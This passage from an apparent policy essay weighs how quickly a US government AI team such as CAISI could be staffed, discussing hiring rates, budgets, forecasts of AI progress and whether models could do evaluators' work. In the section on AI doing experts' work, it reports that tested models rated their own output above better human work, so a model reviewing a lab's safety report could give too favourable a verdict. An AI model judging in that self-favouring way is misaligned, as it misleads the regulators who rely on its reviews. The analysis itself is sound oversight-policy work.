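Such a reserve could have helped with some of the events of 2026, but not all of them. The White House went from Amazon's warning to an export control letter in about a day, so only people already in government could have helped with that decision. Reservists could have joined during the 19 days when Fable was offline. They could also have investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation and within OpenAI's limits. A reserve can therefore add to a permanent team but not replace it, and someone in government has to know enough to call the right people.

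### Building first and deciding later

In *Radical Optionality* (20 April 2026), Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build expertise now, before they decide what rules AI needs. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with AI's military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

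If those assumptions hold, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will have to act before it understands what it is regulating. It may do too little, or panic and impose clumsy rules. Detailed rules written today might suit the wrong technology. The essay's example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But capable staff would be useful whether the government later chose strict rules, light ones or none. The proposal should also appeal to libertarians, because most of its cost falls on taxpayers rather than AI companies.

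Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money". They reason that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost a thousand times over. A more modest calculation is enough to support IFP's plan. If an equipped CAISI had only a 5% chance each year of doing any good, it would be worth its cost as long as that good was worth more than

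$84 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ $1.7 billion.

Preventing two disasters of the size that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic would be enough to justify spending on government expertise. The argument for unlimited spending is weaker, because the government could spend the same money on other ways to reduce the risk, such as securing hospital computers. The supply of specialists is also limited, so beyond some point extra money would mostly raise their salaries or move them from METR to CAISI.

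Another objection is that experts without legal powers may have nothing to examine, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. Winter and Bullock partly answer this, because they also want powers to gather information, protection for whistleblowers, and voluntary and compulsory testing. The rules they want to postpone are detailed instructions on how labs must build their models.

### When would the team be ready?

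Britain's record gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a team from nothing. AISI passed 30 technical staff 11 months after Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 and reached about 100 after 35 months. A US team that started in January 2027 and grew at the same pace would pass 30 in December 2027 and reach about 100 in December 2029.

CAISI already has about 30 people. AISI added roughly three a month between 2024 and 2026, and at that rate CAISI would reach 100 in January 2029. AISI's fastest reported hiring was 23 researchers in about four months. If CAISI could keep up that pace and nobody left, it would reach 100 within a year, in early 2028. The Federation of American Scientists allows 12 to 18 months to recruit 80 to 150 people, which looks optimistic compared with the British record.

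These dates also depend on the budget. By IFP's figures, a hundred people would cost about $46 million a year. CAISI could not afford that many on the $20 million in the House bill.

**How far AI might advance in that time.** By AISI's February 2026 estimate, models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, it would grow about fivefold in the eleven months it took Britain to hire 30 people, since

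2^(11 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.

Over 35 months it would grow about 170-fold. That estimate is not very reliable, because few trends this steep last three years. But a new team clearly could not wait until it had finished hiring to learn how to test models.

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he still saw about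 a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029.

These forecasts concern somewhat different events. If Erdil's median is right, a US team that started from nothing would have 100 people a decade before full automation. If the AI Futures Project is right, the team would have its first 30 people at about the time AI could replace the labs' own researchers, and would not reach 100 until two years later.

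The faster forecast supports the premise that governments cannot close the gap in time, at least if they start from nothing. It gives much weaker support to the conclusion that the labs should stay in charge, because AI that can outdo the best researchers will also outdo the lab staff who are supposed to judge it. The forecast also depends on nobody slowing development down, and governments could try to slow it. A government cannot know which forecaster is right. Even on the AI Futures Project's figures, there is a 35% to 65% chance that AI will not beat experts at nearly everything before 2028, in which case people hired in 2027 would still have useful work.

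### Could AI do the experts' work?

If AI can do expert work, a government might need far fewer specialists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's tasks, which are fairly close to what AISI and CAISI do. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They did better at narrower work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

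Those weaknesses matter a great deal in an evaluator, who has to notice when a surprising result means the test was faulty. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. A regulator that used one to review a lab's safety report could get too favourable an answer, because another copy of the model might have helped write the report.

AI can still help a small team do more, as it did for the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. If AI doubled what each specialist could do, a US team that started in January 2027 would need only 50 people to do the work of 100. At AISI's pace, it would have 50 people around July 2028, instead of 100 in December 2029. But the labs would speed up too, so the team would have more to check.

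If AI does become as good as the best researchers in 2027, governments could buy expertise by paying for computing power instead of competing for people at a million dollars a year. The labs' advantage would then be having the best models first, which they sometimes keep for their own use, as Anthropic did with Model 2. A government limited to public models would be checking a lab's newest system with weaker AI than the lab's own staff had. It could avoid this by requiring labs to let official testers use unreleased models privately for their own analysis. The EU's July rules on access for testers are a step toward this.
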